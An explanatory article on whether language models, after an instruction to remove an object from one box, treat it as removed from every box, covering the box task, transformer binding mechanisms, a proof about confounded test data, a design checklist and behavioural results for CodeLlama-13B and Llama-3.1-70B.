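# Whether language models remove an object everywhere or only from the place named

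## What it means to remove an object everywhere or only from one place

Entity tracking is the task of working out where things are, or what state they are in, after a text has described a series of changes. A language model, a program that continues a text by predicting one word after another, faces this task in recipes, in records of chess games and in computer code. It also faces it in the following short item, which the model has to complete:

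> The pill is in Box 0, the pill and the jar are in Box 3. Remove the pill from Box 0. Box 3 contains the

Removing the pill from Box 0 leaves a pill and a jar in Box 3. A model that lists both as the contents of Box 3 has treated the pill as gone only from Box 0 (local removal), while one that lists only the jar has treated it as gone from every box (global removal). In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026), Tang, Zhao and colleagues tested language models on similar items and found that removal was largely global in those models.

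### The box task

The format comes from *Entity Tracking in Language Models* (Kim and Schuster, 2023). A program generates each text about seven boxes that hold at most three objects each. It draws the objects from 100 common nouns for things that fit in a box, such as "book", "rock" and "brain". The text first describes the boxes' contents, then lists up to twelve operations, and ends with an unfinished sentence about one box, called the queried box, such as "Box 1 contains". Kim and Schuster asked about every box at the start and again after each operation, which makes 7 × 13 = 91 questions for a sequence of twelve operations. They counted an answer as correct only if it listed all the objects in the box and no others, in any order.

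They chose boxes because nothing about a rock indicates which box it will end up in, whereas a model may have learned from its training text that eggs tend to end up in bowls. They also left out instructions that empty a whole box, since these would let a model ignore everything that came before.

PUT adds an object to a box, REMOVE takes an object out of a box, and MOVE takes an object out of one box and adds it to another. Tang and colleagues illustrate all three operations in a single item. The table shows three of the item's seven boxes; the contents of the other four do not change.

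| Text so far | Box 0 | Box 1 | Box 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial description | apple | peach | clock, jar |
| Put the watch into Box 1 | apple | peach, watch | clock, jar |
| Remove the jar from Box 2 | apple | peach, watch | clock |
| Move the apple in Box 0 to Box 1 | empty | peach, watch, apple | clock |

The item ends with "Box 1 contains the", and the right answer is the peach, the watch and the apple. The query is about Box 1, so taking the jar out of Box 2 is an irrelevant removal.

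Tang and colleagues reworded Kim and Schuster's original task, changing "Box 1 contains the apple" in the description to "The apple is in Box 1". This prevents a model from answering by finding earlier text that matches the query and copying the next word. It also puts the object before the box number in every sentence of the description and every operation. Because their query ends in "the", the model has to name something, so they test removal on boxes that still hold at least one object.

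### How a transformer processes the item

The models are transformers, which *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) calls the standard architecture for large language models. A transformer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. All 100 objects in Tang and colleagues' data are single tokens for the models they study, so the experimenter can read one score for "jar" instead of adding up scores for its parts.

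At each token, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, given only the tokens up to that point. After "Box 1 contains the", for example, it assigns a probability to "peach", to "jar", and to every other token in its vocabulary.

Between the input and these probabilities lies a stack of layers. The model holds a vector, a long list of numbers, at each token position, and every layer reads this vector and adds something to it. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) writes the update, in slightly different notation, as

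h(i, l) = h(i, l − 1) + a(i, l) + f(i, l)

where h(i, l) is the vector at position i after layer l, a is the contribution of attention and f that of a feed-forward block, which works on each position separately. The running vector h is the residual stream. At the token "apple" it starts out as little more than a code for the word. By the middle layers it can also carry information about where in the description the apple came.

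Attention is the only step that moves information from one position to another. Each layer has many attention heads. A head at one position forms a query vector, compares it with the key vectors at that position and earlier ones, and copies information mainly from the positions that match best. A head at the final "the" of the example may pick out "peach" from the first sentence this way. Because attention only reaches backwards, the vector at "peach" in the description cannot contain anything from the operations that follow.

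The model takes the residual stream at the last token after the last layer and multiplies it by a matrix with one column per vocabulary token. As *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) describes, this gives each candidate next token a raw score, called its logit, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. The ratio between two tokens' probabilities depends only on the difference between their logits, so if "peach" has a logit 2 higher than "jar", the model gives it about 7.4 times the probability (e² ≈ 7.4). A token's rank is its place in the list of candidates ordered from highest logit to lowest, so a larger number means a less likely token. A token's logit can rise while its rank worsens, for example if a sentence raises the logit of "jar" by 1 and the logits of its rivals by 3, and some of those rivals overtake it.

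### Linking an object to its box

To answer the query at all, a model needs some link between "peach" and "Box 1" that it does not confuse with the link between "apple" and "Box 0". Researchers call this binding. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, studied it with pairs of people and countries, such as Alice with France and Bob with Thailand. On their account the model gives each pair an index k and adds a vector for that index to the internal vectors of both members:

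Γ_E(e, k) = f_E(e) + b_E(k) and Γ_A(a, k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k)

Here f represents the entity e or the attribute a itself, and b represents the index. The model answers a question about Alice with the country that has the same index as Alice.

They tested this by swapping the estimated index vectors of the two countries in a model with about 30 billion parameters. If the account holds, the model should then pair Alice with Thailand. Accuracy on the original pairs fell from 0.99 to 0.00 for one question and from 1.00 to 0.03 for the other. When they also swapped the index vectors of the people, so that the pairs matched again, accuracy returned to 0.97 and 0.99. Using random vectors instead of the index vectors barely reduced accuracy. Altering the model's position codes so that the two names changed places also barely changed its answers, so the index is not just a word's location in the text.

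Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, found a comparable signal in box sentences and called it an ordering ID. In one example, coffee is in Box Z, a stone is in Box M and a map is in Box H. When they moved the internal vector at the queried "Z" one step along the direction that encodes order, the model answered "stone", and when they moved it two steps, the model answered "map". In some items, though, the model repeated or skipped an object.

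In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) studied how the model gets from the link to the answer. They used the box task without any operations and traced the answer of Llama-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, to four groups of attention heads, 72 in all. The first group, at the earlier mention of the queried box, collects information from that box's part of the description. The second, at the box label in the query, picks this up, and the third, at the last token, brings it forward. This information is mainly the object's position in the list. Only the fourth group uses the position to find the object and retrieve the word. When the other heads' outputs were replaced with their averages, these 72 reproduced the full model's accuracy of 0.66, where chance is 0.14.

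Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) later generalised the pattern under the name "lookback" in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*. The model places one copy of a reference, the address, next to information it may need, and another copy, the pointer, at the later token where that information is needed. Attention matches the pointer to the address and retrieves the information beside it. They suggest that training would favour this scheme because a model processes text in order, before the question is available, so it helps to store links that can serve many questions and to resolve one only when the query arrives.

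Position only partly explains how models retrieve an object. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) examined nine models and found that retrieval by position becomes unreliable in the middle of long lists. With twenty groups of entities, it accounted for only about 20% of one small model's behaviour at middle positions. The models compensate with a lexical mechanism, which finds the object through the word it goes with (such as the box label in the query), and a reflexive one, which uses a direct pointer to the answer word. A combination of all three mechanisms predicted the models' next-word probabilities with 95% agreement. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) reports another low-dimensional code for such links, which researchers can manipulate to change a model's output.

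All these links exist in the vectors that the model computes while it processes a particular text. Feng and Steinhardt contrast them with facts such as the capital of France, which a model stores in its weights, the numbers set during training. An instruction to remove a pill from a box is therefore unrelated to editing a model's weights to erase knowledge, which researchers also call "removal".

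### Why removal is the harder case

PUT adds a link, and Tang and colleagues found that it works much like the opening description, though partly through different attention heads. REMOVE has to undo an existing link, but a transformer cannot erase it. The vectors at "The pill is in Box 0" depend only on the text up to that point, so they are identical whether or not a removal follows. The old link therefore stays available to attention, and something in the vectors of the removal sentence, or at the query, has to counteract it when the model produces its answer.

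Word order limits what such a counter-signal can contain. In "Remove the pill from Box 0", the object comes before the box number, so a signal that the model forms at "pill" can draw on the earlier description but not on which box the instruction names. A signal formed at "0" can combine the object with the box. Which signal a model relies on therefore bears on whether removal is global or local.

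Removal is also hard to observe because, when it succeeds, a word does not appear. To study PUT, a researcher can use activation patching, which copies internal vectors from one run of the model into another, and see whether the answer changes to the object from the first run. REMOVE gives the researcher no such answer to look for, and "jar" may be missing for another reason, such as the model scoring another object in the box higher. CodeLlama-13B, a model with additional training on code and the main subject of Tang and colleagues' study, illustrates the problem. On items with a single removal, its first word was acceptable about 84% of the time, but its complete list was right in only 32% of the items with a non-empty queried box. Some of the incorrect lists included the removed object.

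Activation patching is also difficult to use here because it needs a pair of texts that differ in a controlled way, and changing the objects or boxes in a removal sentence often produces an instruction to remove an object that is not in the box.

### Local, global and graded removal

Let S be the set of pairs (o, x) such that object o is in box x. Objects go by their names, so two pills in two boxes give two pairs with the same first member. In the opening item,

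S = {(pill, 0), (pill, 3), (jar, 3)}

and the right answer to a query about box q is the set of all o for which (o, q) is in S. The instruction "Remove o from b" can then change S in two ways:

- Local removal deletes one pair: S becomes S − {(o, b)}.
- Global removal deletes every pair that contains the object: S becomes S − {(o, x) : x is any box}.

Local removal of the pill from Box 0 leaves {(pill, 3), (jar, 3)}, and global removal leaves {(jar, 3)}. If the pill was never in Box 0, local removal changes nothing, while global removal still deletes the pill from Box 3. If a later PUT adds the pill to some box, S includes the new pair under both rules. A model that still leaves the pill out of that box has also made an ordering error, because it lets an earlier removal cancel a later addition.

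S describes the boxes, but a model need not store anything like it. Tang and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that read information off a model's internal vectors, on the last token of the query in CodeLlama-13B. Probes for the contents of all boxes at once stayed below 0.3 in accuracy on the objects that the text mentions (chance is about 0.12), while probes for the queried box alone came close to 0.9 (chance is about 0.5). The hypotheses are therefore best understood as claims about which objects the model suppresses, fully or partly, when it answers a query about a given box.

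Write d(o, x) for the amount by which the removal sentence lowers the score of o, relative to other objects, when x is the queried box. Under purely local removal, d(o, b) is positive and d(o, x) is zero for every other box. Under purely global removal, d(o, x) is positive and equally large for all boxes. In between lies graded removal:

d(o, b) > d(o, x) > 0 for every box x other than b

A graded mechanism can produce either answer to the opening item. Suppose that, before any removal, the logit for "pill" is 2 above that of the strongest wrong candidate for Box 3. If the removal from Box 0 lowers the "pill" logit by 1 relative to that candidate, "pill" stays ahead and the model looks local, but if the drop is 3, "pill" falls behind and the model looks global. Right and wrong answers alone can misrepresent the mechanism, so the size of the suppression needs to be measured separately. A graded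 mechanism is plausible because Tang and colleagues saw stronger suppression in the named box and weaker suppression elsewhere in most of the models they compared.

### What depends on the answer

In the standard box data, every object is in only one box, so a model can get a perfect score even if it removes objects everywhere rather than only from the box named. In ordinary texts, the same thing can be in more than one place. Two bowls in a recipe may both contain sugar, two folders may each hold a file called "notes", and two patients may take the same drug. Taking the sugar out of one bowl, deleting one file or stopping one patient's prescription should leave the other unchanged, but a model that removes objects everywhere would lose track of it.

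Earlier research on entity tracking found a similar gap. Kim and Schuster built their task after reanalysing a study by Li and colleagues (2021), in which a probe recovered the correct state of 75–76% of entities from the internal vectors of two language models. The texts described beakers of coloured liquid and instructions to pour, mix or drain them. In most cases the beaker had not changed since the opening description. In many others it was empty at the end, which a model can infer from an instruction to drain it, without any tracking. Accuracy was 86.8% on these easy cases, which made up 87.6% of the total, and 3.1% on the rest.

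## Why test data with unique objects cannot separate the hypotheses

Kim and Schuster designed the box task to exclude the easy cases that had inflated the beaker results, but one remains. As long as every object is in only one box, removing an object from the named box gives the same answers as removing it everywhere.

### Proof from the definitions

Let S be, as before, the set of pairs (o, x), taken just before the model reads "Remove o from b", and let S_local and S_global be what local and global removal leave of it. Global removal deletes everything that local removal deletes, so the results can differ only in pairs that local removal keeps and global removal deletes:

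S_local − S_global = {(o, x) in S : x ≠ b}

This set is empty exactly when no box other than b contains o. If o is in b and every object is in at most one box, the set is empty, so S_local = S_global.

The same holds for a text with many operations, provided that objects stay unique. They do in the standard data, because PUT only adds objects that are new to the text, as Tang and colleagues point out, and neither REMOVE nor MOVE creates a second copy. Even if a model starts a MOVE by deleting the object everywhere, it then places the object in its new location. Both rules therefore produce the same S after every operation and the same answer to every question.

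The rules produce different worlds only if the object is in some box other than b when the model reads the removal. The answers differ only if the question is also about such a box and no later operation changes whether the object is there. The object does not have to be in b, although removing it from b is then a strange instruction.

An example from Kim and Schuster's paper illustrates this. The second column below lists the contents of the seven boxes before the last operation. That operation removes the mirror and the sheet from Box 3, which is equivalent to applying the rule once to each object.

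| Box | Before the removal | After local removal | After global removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | painting | painting | painting |
| 1 | bell | bell | bell |
| 2 | empty | empty | empty |
| 3 | egg, mirror, sheet | egg | egg |
| 4 | chemical, glass, milk | chemical, glass, milk | chemical, glass, milk |
| 5 | disk, wire, gift | disk, wire, gift | disk, wire, gift |
| 6 | knife, guitar | knife, guitar | knife, guitar |

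The last two columns are identical. If Box 0 had contained a second mirror from the start, local removal would leave the painting and a mirror in Box 0, and global removal would leave only the painting. The answers for the other six boxes would still agree, so only one of the seven possible questions could distinguish local from global removal.

The standard test set has 90,090 questions, 91 for each of 990 texts. By the proof, none of these questions can separate local from global removal, however well a model answers them.

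### How a controlled design left the shortcut in

Kim and Schuster's program drew 2,200 starting states at random, with an expected two objects per box. It applied twelve operations to each state and used fixed templates to turn the results into sentences. It chose only from operations that were valid in the current state, so no sentence describes removing an object from a box that does not contain it.

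They had good reason to control the data this tightly. In the beaker texts, 62.7% of the states were unchanged and 32.4% were empty. A second experiment by Li and colleagues used text-based games in which some facts never varied, such as the chest of drawers being in the bedroom. A baseline that ignored the text and gave the most common answer from the training data reached 88.5% accuracy, which makes the probe's 96.9% less impressive. In a third experiment, Li and colleagues transplanted internal vectors from one text into another, but the vectors always came from a text in which the beaker was drained, so the word "drain" alone could explain the effect.

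From these problems Kim and Schuster derived four requirements for a test of entity tracking:

1. The states in the test should not follow patterns that are likely to occur in the model's training text.
2. No single word or phrase should predict an entity's state without the preceding text.
3. Any examples used for training or demonstration should share few words with the test items.
4. A model should not be able to solve the task by filling slots in a template it has already encountered.

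To meet the fourth requirement, they gave each starting state a signature, such as 2111111 for two objects in the first box and one in each of the others, and made sure that no starting description in the test data was the same as one in the training data apart from the object names. For the third, they wrote a variant in which the demonstrations use different words, such as "Take the furby out of Container A". Another variant includes an instruction to move the contents of one box to another without naming them, so a model has to work out from the earlier text which objects move.

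These precautions mainly guard against models that skip part of the text. A model that removes objects globally still has to use the opening description and every PUT and MOVE. It ignores only the box number in the removal sentence, which is redundant when objects are unique because the earlier text already determines where each object is.

The second requirement comes closest to excluding global removal. Kim and Schuster ask about boxes, and "Remove the jar from Box 2" does not by itself reveal what is left in Box 2. But it does reveal that the jar is now in no box, and since PUT only adds new objects, the jar stays out of every box until the end of the text. The sentence therefore settles the jar's state much as "drain" settled a beaker's. If Kim and Schuster had applied the requirement to objects as well as boxes, it would have ruled out their own standard data.

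One of Kim and Schuster's variants nearly meets the condition for separating the rules. It adds adjectives to the objects' names, so a text can include a big brain and a small brain, but it drops the adjective from an operation if the box involved contains only one brain. "Remove the brain from Box 1" can then occur while another brain is in Box 4. However, they broke down accuracy on this variant only by the number of operations that affected the queried box. A removal from Box 1 does not affect Box 4, so if a model wrongly dropped the brain from Box 4, the error would be grouped with ordinary failures on unchanged boxes. The adjectives in the opening description also distinguish the two brains in a way that two identical pills would not be distinguished.

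### Early results, now history

Kim and Schuster ran their GPT-3 experiments in January 2023. Of the four models in their main comparison, only OpenAI's text-davinci-003 consistently did better than a baseline that guesses up to three objects from the clauses that mention the queried box. It still listed a box's contents correctly in more than a quarter of cases after seven changes to that box. The original GPT-3 and two versions of Google's Flan-T5 mostly repeated the opening description. In a further comparison, models with code in their training data did better than models trained mainly on text. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024), by Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal, followed up on this finding with the same standard data.

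*Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) replaced the boxes with naturalistic stories and found that models did far better than earlier studies had reported. It disputes the claim that entity tracking requires at least 13 billion parameters and 500 billion additional tokens of code, or 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens of code.

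One of the old results still illustrates the confound. Kim and Schuster trained T5, a smaller model, on examples of the task, and it reached near-perfect accuracy on the standard data. We would expect that score from either perfect local removal or perfect global removal. Both rules also give the same answers in the training examples, so more training of this kind would not favour either rule.

### What Tang and colleagues changed

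Tang and colleagues generated ten versions of the data for different experiments. The table shows the main ones.

| Operations in each text | Operation sequences | Most objects in a box | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 12, of all three kinds | 5,000 | 3 | Training and testing probes |
| One PUT | 50,000 | 4 | Tracing the attention heads behind PUT |
| One REMOVE | 7,000 | 3 | Changing internal vectors in removal sentences |
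| One MOVE | 50,000 | 4 | Changing internal vectors for the box that an object leaves |
| Three sets of diagnostic items | 300 per set | 3 | Behavioural tests |

The 7,000 sequences with one removal make 49,000 items, because each sequence has a question about each of the seven boxes. Using a single removal makes it easier to attribute a change in the model's output to that removal, but it cannot show how removals interact with other operations. Outside the diagnostic sets, every box starts with at least one object, which keeps the descriptions similar in length. Only the diagnostic sets were built to separate local from global removal. The other versions still have unique objects, so they are useful instead for studying the model's scores and internal vectors.

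Wording descriptions as "The apple is in Box 1" keeps a model from copying its answer out of them. This matters even more when objects are not unique. Suppose the description says that Box 3 contains the pill and the jar, the text removes another pill from Box 0, and the query is "Box 3 contains the". A model that copies will answer "pill", which is also the right answer under local removal. Without the rewording, a model that ignores removals could therefore appear to handle them correctly. The rewording also means that scores on the new data are not directly comparable with earlier ones, and the results may depend on the fixed order of object and box number.

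Using only single-token objects simplifies scoring but limits which names can be tested. Kim and Schuster tested generalisation with rare words such as "pomelo" and "Flav-R-Straw", and many such names would not fit into one token. Results on common nouns may not carry over to file names, drug names or people's full names, where a model has to suppress several tokens in sequence.

Tang and colleagues left out items in which the queried box is empty, because CodeLlama-13B often fails to answer "nothing" for them. In the version with all three kinds of operation, its accuracy on items with one operation on the queried box was 5.1% with empty boxes included and 12.6% without them. Leaving these items out keeps a separate weakness from affecting the results, but it also excludes every item in which the removal takes out the last object. Those items would directly test whether the removal worked,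 since any object the model named would be wrong.

Tang and colleagues measured how a removal changes an object's score by using boxes with two objects and removing the first one listed. Models tend to name objects in the order the text lists them. If Box 0 contains the apple and the cake and the text removes the cake, a model that ignores the removal will still correctly start with "apple". Removing the apple instead means the model has to change its answer. The measurements therefore apply to first-listed objects, and suppression may be stronger or weaker for objects later in the list.

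For most of the internal analyses, Tang and colleagues used only items on which the model's first word was an acceptable object. It makes little sense to look for the mechanism behind a correct removal in items the model got wrong. But the criterion is lenient, because an item can pass even if the model goes on to name objects from a neighbouring box. On items with a single removal, CodeLlama-13B's complete answers included 83% of the correct objects, but only 54% of the objects they named were correct.

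Filtering can also bias a measurement, because it may select items in which suppression happened to be strong. Tang and colleagues checked this by comparing correct and incorrect items. The removed object's logit changed by about the same amount in both groups, and its rank worsened slightly less in the correct items. They concluded that most failures probably have a cause other than weak suppression, so the filter seems to bias this measurement little.

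With items that separate the hypotheses, the same filter would remove the evidence for global removal. Suppose a model keeps the pill in Box 3 in 30 of 100 such items and drops it in the other 70. Keeping only the correct items leaves the 30 in which the model behaved as if removal were local. Any filter has to use a different item, such as the same text without the removal.

### Why counterfactual sentences break down

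Activation patching needs a second, altered version of each text. This is easy to make for PUT. Tang and colleagues replaced every object with a new one, such as the apple with a cup and the watch with a melon, and every operation remained valid. The same replacement works for a removal, but it does not isolate the role of the box, because the altered sentence still removes an object from the same box.

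To isolate that role, the two versions should differ only in the box number, but when objects are unique, at most one of those versions can be legal. In the item from the previous section, the text removes the jar from Box 2. Just before the removal, there are nine objects in seven boxes, which gives 63 possible sentences of the form "Remove the *object* from Box *number*". Only nine are legal, one for each object. The experimenter can keep Box 2 and change the jar to the clock, the only other legal choice, but cannot keep the jar and change the box, because all six alternatives are illegal. The same problem affects every item in the standard data, because an object that is in only one box can be removed only from that box.

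An illegal sentence is also hard to interpret. If the jar is in Box 2 and the text says to remove it from Box 5, nothing changes under a strictly local reading. A reader might equally conclude that the box number is a mistake and the jar is gone, or that Box 5 held a second jar all along. If the model's vectors differ between the legal and illegal versions, the difference may come from the new box number or from the contradiction. Tang and colleagues used removals of this kind as one of their behavioural tests, where only the model's answer matters, but they are much less suitable as a source of vectors to copy into another run.

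Duplicate objects solve the problem. If Box 0 and Box 3 each contain a pill, then "Remove the pill from Box 0" and "Remove the pill from Box 3" are both legal, and they differ in a single token.

### A checklist for data that can separate the hypotheses

The following four texts start with the same description, in which the clock and the pill are in Box 0 and the pill and the jar are in Box 3. The question in each text is what Box 3 contains.

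| Operation | Answer under local removal | Answer under global removal | Answer if the model ignores removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | pill, jar | pill, jar | pill, jar |
| Remove the clock from Box 0 | pill, jar | pill, jar | pill, jar |
| Remove the pill from Box 0 | pill, jar | jar | pill, jar |
| Remove the pill from Box 3 | jar | jar | pill, jar |

The third text separates local from global removal, and the fourth separates local removal from no removal. The checklist below generalises this design. Points 2, 3 and 7 follow Tang and colleagues' practice, and the others are inferences from the proof and the design problems above.

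1. When the model reads the removal, a box other than the one named contains the same object. The question is about that other box, and no later operation involves the object.
2. The queried box also contains at least one other object, so that the model has something to name under either rule.
3. Every item has a match without the removal. If the model leaves out the pill there too, its absence after the removal is no evidence of suppression.
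4. Every item has a match that removes a different object from the same box. An extra sentence may change the scores of all objects, whatever it says, and this match shows how much of the change depends on naming the pill.
5. Every item has a match that removes the object from the queried box itself. A model that keeps the pill in this case is not carrying out removals, and its correct answers elsewhere do not count as local removal.
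6. The order of the boxes, the object's place in each list and the distance between the removal and the query all vary independently of the right answer. Otherwise a preference for the first or the most recent mention could look like either rule.
7. The query does not repeat the wording of the description.
8. The experimenter scores the duplicated object itself, or the complete list, because a model that starts with "jar" may still go on to name the pill.
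9. Any selection of items depends only on the model's answers to the matched items in points 3 to 5, and the experimenter reports how many items it excludes.

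## Behavioural tests on which the hypotheses disagree

After finding signs of global removal inside the models, Tang and colleagues wrote three sets of test items that a model should get wrong if it removes objects everywhere. CodeLlama-13B and the larger, general-purpose Llama-3.1-70B both left out objects that should have stayed in the queried box, and CodeLlama-13B did so more often. It is less clear how many of these omissions the removals caused, because models also give incomplete lists for other reasons.

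### The three scenarios

Tang and colleagues print shortened examples. The versions below keep their wording and add contents for the remaining boxes. In the wrong-box scenario, the text removes an object from a box that does not contain it:

> The pill is in Box 0, the clock is in Box 1, the book is in Box 2, the hat is in Box 3, the brain is in Box 4, the pin is in Box 5, the cup is in Box 6. Remove the hat from Box 0. Box 3 contains the

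The answer is the hat under local removal, while global removal leaves the model with nothing correct to name.

In the same-name scenario, two boxes contain objects with the same name, and the text removes one of them:

> The pill is in Box 0, the clock is in Box 1, the book is in Box 2, the jar and the pill are in Box 3, the brain is in Box 4, the pin is in Box 5, the cup is in Box 6. Remove the pill from Box 0. Box 3 contains the

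In the put-back scenario, the text removes an object and then puts it into another box:

> The apple is in Box 0, the peach is in Box 1, the clock is in Box 2, the book is in Box 3, the brain is in Box 4, the pin is in Box 5, the cup is in Box 6. Remove the peach in Box 1. Put the peach in Box 0. Box 0 contains the

The right answer is the apple and the peach. Global removal gives it too, unless the removal also cancels the later PUT.

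| Scenario | Local removal | Global removal, in order | Global removal, ignoring order | No removal at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong box | hat | nothing | nothing | hat |
| Same name | jar, pill | jar | jar | jar, pill |
| Put back | apple, peach | apple, peach | apple | apple, peach |

The first and last columns are identical, so a good result is evidence of local removal only if the model does remove objects when the text names the queried box. Llama-3.1-70B does handle ordinary operations. Given an instruction and two worked examples, it correctly listed the queried box's contents in 91.3% of the standard items in which one operation affected that box.

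### How to score an answer

Tang and colleagues used greedy decoding, in which the model always continues with its highest-scoring token, so the same text always produces the same answer. They then computed three scores. Here, "critical object" means the object that global removal would wrongly delete from the queried box (the hat, the pill and the peach in the three examples).

- Recall is the number of correct objects the model names, divided by the number of correct objects in the box.
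- Precision is the number of correct objects the model names, divided by the number of all objects it names.
- The degeneration rate is the share of items in which the model leaves out the critical object.

Suppose the model completes the same-name example with "jar and the book", when Box 3 contains the jar and the pill. The model has named one of the two correct objects, so recall is 0.5. One of the two objects it named is correct, so precision is also 0.5. The pill is missing, so the item counts towards the degeneration rate. Other answers to the same item would score as follows.

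| Answer | Recall | Precision | Counts as degeneration |
|---|---|---|---|
| jar, pill | 1 | 1 | no |
| jar | 0.5 | 1 | yes |
| pill | 0.5 | 1 | no |
| jar, book | 0.5 | 0.5 | yes |
| jar, pill, book | 1 | 0.67 | no |

"Jar" and "pill" have the same recall and precision, but only "jar" fits global removal. This is why a separate degeneration rate is useful.

The rate counts omissions, whatever their cause. After "jar", the model can either continue with "and" or end the sentence. If it ends the sentence, the pill is missing even if the model would have named it after "and". Under graded removal, a rate of 0.56 would mean that suppression changed the answer in 56% of the items, not that removal is 56% as strong in other boxes as in the named one.

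### Results

Each scenario has 300 items. The intervals in the last column are not from Tang and colleagues. All but the last row use the formula p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/300), which is unreliable for rates near zero, so the last row uses a Wilson interval.

| Scenario | Model | Recall | Precision | Degeneration rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong box | CodeLlama-13B | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.84 | 0.80–0.88 |
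| Wrong box | Llama-3.1-70B | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.43–0.55 |
| Same name | CodeLlama-13B | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.56 | 0.50–0.62 |
| Same name | Llama-3.1-70B | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.27 | 0.22–0.32 |
| Put back | CodeLlama-13B | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Put back | Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.00–0.03 |

The two models differ by far more than sampling error in every scenario. But the intervals only account for the program's random choice of objects and boxes. All items in a scenario follow one template, and a different wording could shift the rates outside the intervals.

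If a model always listed everything it treated as present, purely local removal would give a degeneration rate of 0 in all three scenarios, and purely global removal would give a rate of 1 in the wrong-box and same-name scenarios. Most observed rates are well away from both 0 and 1. Graded removal would produce such rates, but so would a mixture of global removal in some items and unrelated errors in others.

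### Removing an object from the wrong box

The wrong-box scenario has the highest degeneration rates but is the hardest to interpret, because a reader may think "Box 0" is a mistake. In that case, the hat is gone and leaving it out is the right answer.

A model could reach this answer with purely local removal, by looking up where the hat is and removing it from Box 3 only. The wrong-box items cannot distinguish this strategy from a removal that ignores the box number. Kim and Schuster's standard data contains no such contradictions, so it doesn't show how the models handle them.

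If some omissions are repairs, the degeneration rate should be lower when the instruction is valid. In the same-name scenario, the rate is 0.28 lower for CodeLlama-13B and 0.22 lower for Llama-3.1-70B. Each difference has a sampling error of about 0.07 to 0.08. But the scenarios also differ in other ways. The same-name description mentions the pill twice, which may make the model more likely to name it. In the printed wrong-box example, Box 3 contains only the hat, so a model that suppresses the hat has to name an object from another box. This would lower precision, which is 0.61 and 0.63 in the wrong-box scenario and 0.85 for both models in the same-name scenario.

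One proposed test is to reword the instruction, which could reduce the ambiguity. "Remove the hat, if there is one, from Box 0" does not presuppose a hat in Box 0, so there is no mistake to repair. If the model still removes the hat from Box 3, that would be better evidence of global removal. A second proposal is to ask people to complete the original items, which would show how common the repair reading is.

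### Removing one of two objects with the same name

The same-name scenario has the fewest confounds of the three. The instruction is valid because Box 0 contains a pill, and it has only one operation, so order cannot matter. Tang and colleagues' example also leaves the jar in Box 3 under either rule.

One ambiguity remains because the description says that "the pill" is in Box 0 and later that "the pill" is in Box 3. In English, a second "the pill" usually refers to the pill already mentioned. Kim and Schuster distinguish entity tracking from working out which expressions refer to the same thing, which they list as another part of understanding a text. A model that takes both mentions to mean one pill could reasonably conclude that none is left after the text removes "the pill". The resulting omission would look like global removal, even though the model had misjudged the number of pills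 rather than the scope of the instruction.

The description could instead say that a pill is in Box 0 and another pill is in Box 3. If the degeneration rate for CodeLlama-13B stayed near 0.56, it would be unlikely that the model was treating the two mentions as one pill. If the rate fell sharply, much of the apparent global removal would come from that confusion. The original wording also matters in practice, since real texts often use one name for several things without saying that they are different.

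### Putting a removed object into another box

In the put-back scenario, a model fails only if its removal is global and also ignores order. To see why, imagine a model that first collects every placement in the text and then deletes whatever the removals name. In the example, the placements that involve the apple or the peach are

A = {(apple, 0), (peach, 1), (peach, 0)}

If this model removes locally, it deletes (peach, 1) and correctly leaves the apple and the peach in Box 0, even though it ignored the order. If it removes globally, it deletes both pairs with the peach and leaves only the apple. A model that removes globally but works through the text in order deletes the peach from Box 1, then adds it to Box 0, and also gets the right answer.

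Models may ignore the order of the operations. Tang and colleagues trained probes to read earlier states of the queried box from the last token of the query. If the model applied the operations one after another, earlier states should be easiest to read in earlier layers. The probes did not show this pattern, which suggests that the model combines the operations in parallel.

Llama-3.1-70B left out the critical object in only 1% of the put-back items. This is strong evidence that, at least in these short texts, the model does not use a global removal that ignores order. A global removal applied in order predicts the same success, so the result does not rule it out. The items may also be easy because the last sentence before the query names both the peach and Box 0. A model that relies heavily on the most recent sentence will name the peach regardless of how it handles the removal.

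CodeLlama-13B's rate of 0.62 also has a plausible explanation that does not involve removal. In a separate test, Tang and colleagues gave the model texts whose only operation was a PUT. It listed all the objects correctly in about 19% of items, with a recall of 0.66 and a precision of 0.91. The model usually named the objects from the description or those from the PUT sentence, but rarely both. The put-back scenario requires both, because the apple comes from the description and the peach from the PUT. If CodeLlama-13B names only the apple, the item counts as degeneration even if the removal had no effect.

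The put-back scores, a recall of 0.61 and a precision of 0.85, are only slightly worse than those for texts without a removal. The comparison is rough because the two datasets contain boxes of different sizes. It would be more informative to know how often CodeLlama-13B left out the PUT object, rather than the description objects, when there was no removal, but Tang and colleagues do not report this. They report that erasing the remove tag repaired a smaller share of CodeLlama-13B's failures in the put-back scenario than in the others, and they attribute this to the need to order the operations.

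### The missing baseline

When Tang and colleagues measured the scores of removed objects, they compared each text with a version that had no removal. They report no such comparison for the three behavioural scenarios, so it is unclear how often the model would have left out the critical object if nothing had been removed.

A hypothetical version of the same-name scenario, in which Box 0 also contains a clock, illustrates how much this could matter. The experimenter runs four versions of 300 items and counts how often the model leaves the pill out of Box 3. The numbers are invented except for the rate of 0.56 in the third row, which comes from the actual results.

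| Operation in the text | Items without the pill | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 0.30 |
| Remove the clock from Box 0 | 120 | 0.40 |
| Remove the pill from Box 0 | 168 | 0.56 |
| Remove the pill from Box 3 | 240 | 0.80 |

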